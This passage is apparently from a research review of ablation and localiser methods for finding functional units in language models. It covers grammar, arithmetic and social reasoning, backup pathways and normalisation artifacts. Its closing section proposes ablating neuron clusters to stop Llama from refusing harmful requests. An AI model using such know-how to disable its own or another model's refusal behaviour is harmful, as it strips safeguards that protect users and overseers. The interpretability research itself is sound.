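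In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied the two localisers again on a larger scale. They tested 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters, on three benchmarks for social reasoning and three for mathematics. They drew 15 random sets of units per model instead of three. Ablating the top 1% of units did not do significantly more damage than ablating random units on any benchmark. On MATH, ablating the bottom 1% did significantly more damage than ablating the top 1% or random units.

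Jamaa and colleagues describe the bottom units as the least active, but they ranked units by t-value, so the bottom units respond most strongly to the control condition. For the arithmetic contrast, these units respond more to easy sums than to hard ones, and they may well do arithmetic. In models where a unit's sign is arbitrary, a selective unit is also as likely to rank at the bottom as at the top. The surprising damage from the bottom units is therefore weak evidence against the method.

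The comparison with random units is a more serious problem for the localiser, although with only 11 models (five for the image benchmarks), the test could have missed a moderate effect. Jamaa and colleagues also found that ablating the units selected for arithmetic did more damage on all three social benchmarks than ablating those selected for understanding other minds. The arithmetic contrast may have selected units that matter for many tasks. It may also have selected units that respond to three-digit numbers, since only the hard problems used such numbers.

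### Grammar units tested on new sentences

The localiser works better for grammar. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, using 1,000 pairs of sentences for each phenomenon. Each pair had one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. The researchers compared the absolute values of the activations, to avoid the problem of arbitrary signs, and chose the top units using half the pairs. They then ablated those units and measured how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence in the other half.

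The selection was highly reproducible. Depending on the phenomenon, the top 1% from one half of the pairs shared between 63% and 95% of its units with the top 1% from the other half, when chance would give about 1%. Ablation reduced accuracy by the following number of percentage points, averaged over phenomena and models:

| Ablation | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
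| 1% set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1% set to an average value | 7.88 | 5.82 |

When 0.5% of the units were switched off, the selected units did 5.5 times as much damage as random ones. At 5%, they did only 1.2 times as much, because losing any 5% of its units damages a model. Small ablations are therefore more informative, and the random sets must be the same size as the selected one. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) shows the effect of set size in Mamba-2, a non-transformer language model. One set of components seemed to have about five to six times the effect of another because the sets differed in size.

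The models again differed greatly. Ablating the top 1% of units lowered Gemma-3-4B's score by 20.9 points and DeepSeek-7B's by only 0.8. Scores also did not fall more for phenomena with more reproducible units. A larger set of sentences would make the list of units more stable, but these results give no reason to expect the model to depend more on those units.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found that different kinds of agreement, such as "the key is" and "these keys", shared 15% to 23% of their top units, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other phenomena. Some of this overlap may come from a general response to odd sentences. When they replaced a noun or verb with an unsuitable one but kept the grammar correct, the units that responded overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. They did not ablate the shared units separately, so it is unknown whether the models rely on them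 for several kinds of agreement.

### Units that follow the behaviour without causing it

A t-test measures how much a unit's activation differs between two conditions. The effect of switching the unit off also depends on how strongly the rest of the network uses it. If $y$ is the model's tendency to refuse, for example, then setting unit $j$ to zero changes it by roughly

$$\Delta y \approx -a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

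where the derivative is the sensitivity of $y$ to the unit's activation. Suppose units A and B both average 2 on refused prompts and 0 on answered ones, with the same amount of noise. They have the same t-value. If the sensitivity is 1.5 for A and 0 for B, zeroing A lowers $y$ by about 3 on refused prompts, and zeroing B does nothing. B registers the refusal, but nothing that affects $y$ depends on it. A third unit, C, might have an activation of 10 on every prompt and a sensitivity of 1.5. Its t-value is 0, yet zeroing it lowers $y$ by about 15.

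Xu ablated attention heads at different stages of training and found that a head's attention pattern did not always match its importance. At one stage, heads that usually attend to the previous token already did so sharply, but ablating them did no particular damage. In two models, heads that came to attend to the first token became important about two billion training tokens before that attention pattern appeared.

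A unit can also contribute to a behaviour without being necessary for it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined ten sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2, each of which responds to one person's name, in a task where the model has to work out who received something. Removing a feature weakened the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.67 logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities) on prompts about that person, and had almost no effect on other prompts. The model still answered 98.4% of the prompts correctly with the five most selective features removed. This figure may understate the features' importance, because each one matters only for its own name and many of the test prompts may involve other people.

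### Backup pathways

If several units do the same job, a researcher who switches them off one at a time may conclude that none of them matters. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a network in which some units clearly distinguish function words, such as "the", from content words. Switching off one such unit changed the model's prediction error by less than 0.001. Removing the function-word direction from the layer's output, which affects every unit that carries it, did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction.

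Removing any one of the six neurons that make Llama choose a vowel after "an" has almost no effect, but Shilov and colleagues found that the damage increases quickly as more are removed. With the other hidden neurons in those layers already off, removing the strongest of the six and one particular other moved the model's predictions 0.65 away from the original, and removing a third as well moved them 2.20 away.

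Backups can also be elsewhere in the network. When Xu ablated nine co-active heads in Pythia 1B, the score for the correct next token fell by 3 logits, but the average prediction error rose by only 0.05. Xu attributes this to later layers partly making up for the missing heads. A simpler possibility is that the other tokens' scores fell too. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so if every score had fallen by 3, the predictions would be exactly the same. The fall in accuracy from 28% to 21% is better evidence that the heads mattered.

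Ablating units together can also hide their effects. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) found that some neurons help with a task while others hinder it. A set that contains both kinds may appear unimportant because their effects cancel, just as opposite responses cancel in a group average.

### What zeroing does to the rest of the network

Ablation can also make units look more important than they are. If a unit's activation is always large, setting it to zero may give the later layers an input they never received in training.

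Ablating one unit in a block's output also rescales the others, because Llama divides the whole list by its root mean square, a measure of its overall size, before each block. Suppose one of the 4,096 entries is 60 and all the others are 0.5 or −0.5. The root mean square is then about 1.06. If a researcher sets the large entry to zero, the root mean square falls to 0.50, and every other entry reaches the next block about 2.1 times as large as before. The ablation has changed all 4,096 inputs, so the resulting damage is weak evidence of what the one unit was for.

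This may explain some of the erratic results for random units. If one coordinate is very large at the output of all 32 blocks, a random sample of 1% of the units has a 28% chance of including it at least once. One of the three random sets for Qwen2.5-3B may have contained such a unit, which would account for that model's 17-point loss on ToMi. AlKhamissi and colleagues publish only the average over the three sets, so readers cannot tell whether one did.

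Setting each unit to its average activation is gentler. It removes the unit's variation but keeps its usual level, so unit C in the example above would hardly change. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tried a version of this, and the damage from ablating random units more than tripled. They seem to have used a single average over all units and layers instead of each unit's own, and this single value could be unusual for many units. It was almost zero in five of the seven models, so most of the extra damage probably came from the other two, GPT-2 XL and Gemma.

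Researchers can also replace the activation with its value on a closely matched prompt. If the prompts are "the key" and "the keys", this removes the information about number and keeps most of the other information. Activation patching in topographic networks works the same way.

Whatever the replacement, the researcher should also test unrelated tasks, because some units are essential to every task. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, masking a small set of neurons made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct collapse, whereas a random set had to include almost 10% of all neurons before accuracy on four benchmarks fell to zero. If a contrast happened to select such essential neurons, they would appear to be the basis of whatever behaviour the researcher tested.

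### Choosing units by their effect

A ranking can take the unit's influence into account from the start. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* uses pairs of problems that are almost the same but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Each hidden neuron's score is

$$\text{score}_j = (a_j - a_j')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}$$

where $a_j$ and $a_j'$ are its activations on the two problems and $L$ measures the model's preference for the right answer over the other one. Unit B would score zero, however clearly it distinguished the two problems.

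The study did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. It replaced the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons for one task with their values from the alternative problems, then tested the model on the other 45 tasks. Accuracy fell by the following number of percentage points:

| Neurons chosen for | Other tasks of the same type | Tasks of other types |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
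| Arithmetic, logic and code | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

After losing the language neurons, the models made grammatical mistakes but could still reason, a separation that AlKhamissi and colleagues could not test. But the two studies mean different things by language. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with non-words, which finds units involved in reading any sentence. The other study compared phrases such as "the key" and "the keys", which differ only in number, so it finds neurons for particular distinctions. Removing them leaves the model able to understand the question.

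Even the neurons for social reasoning had a specific effect, though the smallest of the four. The gradient may not be the only reason for the better results, because the study also used larger models, hidden neurons instead of block outputs, and many more examples. More examples alone may help. *On Emergent Social World Models* kept the t-test but used 100 new stories per condition, covering false beliefs, communication, economic games and moral judgements. It reports causal evidence for units involved in understanding other minds, which the ten-story localiser had not clearly provided. But too few examples can't fully explain the earlier failures, since the arithmetic localiser already had 100 problems per condition.

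### What groups would add

Backup pathways justify ablating many units at once, but not clustering them, because ablating the top-ranked 1% of units in Llama already switches off more than a thousand. To add anything, clustering has to find units that the ranking misses or divide the ranked units into groups with different functions.

There is some evidence that clustering can separate neurons by function. *ADAG* (2026) automatically clusters the neurons that contribute to a single answer, then zeroes one cluster at a time. On a prompt that the model completes with "Austin" (probability 96.5%), zeroing most clusters made little difference. Zeroing a cluster linked to capital cities changed the answer to "Texas" (93.4%). Zeroing one linked to Dallas and Texas lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. A single ranked list of the same neurons would not have separated the step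 that finds the state from the step that finds its capital. These results come from individual prompts, so they don't show that the clusters have the same functions on other prompts.

Shilov and colleagues made their random groups by swapping neurons within each layer between groups that had already passed. The shuffled groups therefore had the same sizes and layers as the originals and contained the same individually important neurons, but in different combinations. They accounted for part of the prediction on only about 3% of prompts, compared with about 10% for the original groups, so it matters which neurons are grouped together.

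The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that the fMRI procedure can be copied directly. When Shilov and colleagues built groups from the most active neurons, ignoring their effect on the prediction, the groups covered only 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled groups. This method uses only which neurons are among the five most active in their layer, so it differs somewhat from clustering by correlation. Still, the result suggests that activity alone is a poor guide to which neurons work together to produce an answer.

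Ranking single neurons can also recover a known group. An earlier study found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama that the model uses for addition, some of which it also uses to calculate with hours, months and weekdays. When Shilov and colleagues ranked the neurons in that layer by their average effect on the answer, the top 40 included 17 of the 28 for addition and 14 of the 15 for weekdays. If a researcher already has prompts for the behaviour, a simple ranking may find most of the group without clustering.

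### The missing comparison

No study up to early December 2026 seems to have compared equal numbers of units chosen singly, by cluster and at random. Most ablation studies, including the one by Hod and colleagues on image networks, test either single units or clusters against random sets. *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* comes close by scoring single neurons in Qwen3 and then clustering the most sensitive ones, but it only proposes the clusters as targets for later interventions.

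The experiment would be fairly cheap. For refusal, a researcher could cluster Llama's hidden neurons on ordinary text, test the clusters on labelled prompts and keep the significant ones. If these contained 287 neurons, every other set would have 287 as well:

- the neurons with the largest individual t-values on the same labelled prompts, ignoring sign
- the neurons with the largest estimated effect on refusal
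- at least 100 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer and similar average activations.

The researcher would ablate each set of units in turn and measure refusal on new kinds of request and performance on unrelated tasks. The best set is the one that reduces refusal most for a given loss of performance on those tasks. Replacing activations with their values on matched prompts that the model answered would avoid most of the problems with zeroing them.

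The test needs many prompts. If the model still refuses about 60% of 4,000 harmful requests after each ablation, the difference in refusal rate between two ablated sets has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so a 3-point gap would be reasonably clear. It also needs several models, because in the grammar study the same procedure lowered one model's score by 0.8 points and another's by 20.9.

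It would be worth repeating the selection with 20, 200 and 2,000 labelled prompts of each kind. With 2,000, the single-neuron rankings should be accurate, so clusters could outperform them only by including neurons with low individual scores. With 20, the rankings would be mostly noise, so clusters formed on ordinary text would be most likely to outperform them. An advantage that appeared only with 20 prompts would still be useful for behaviours such as deception, where researchers may have few examples.

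The comparison also depends on how many neurons the clusters share with the t-value ranking. If they share 250 of the 287, any difference in effect comes from the 37 unique to each set, and the researcher should ablate those separately. If they share few, and ablating either set stops the model from refusing, then refusal depends on more neurons than either method found, and neither set is the refusal unit.
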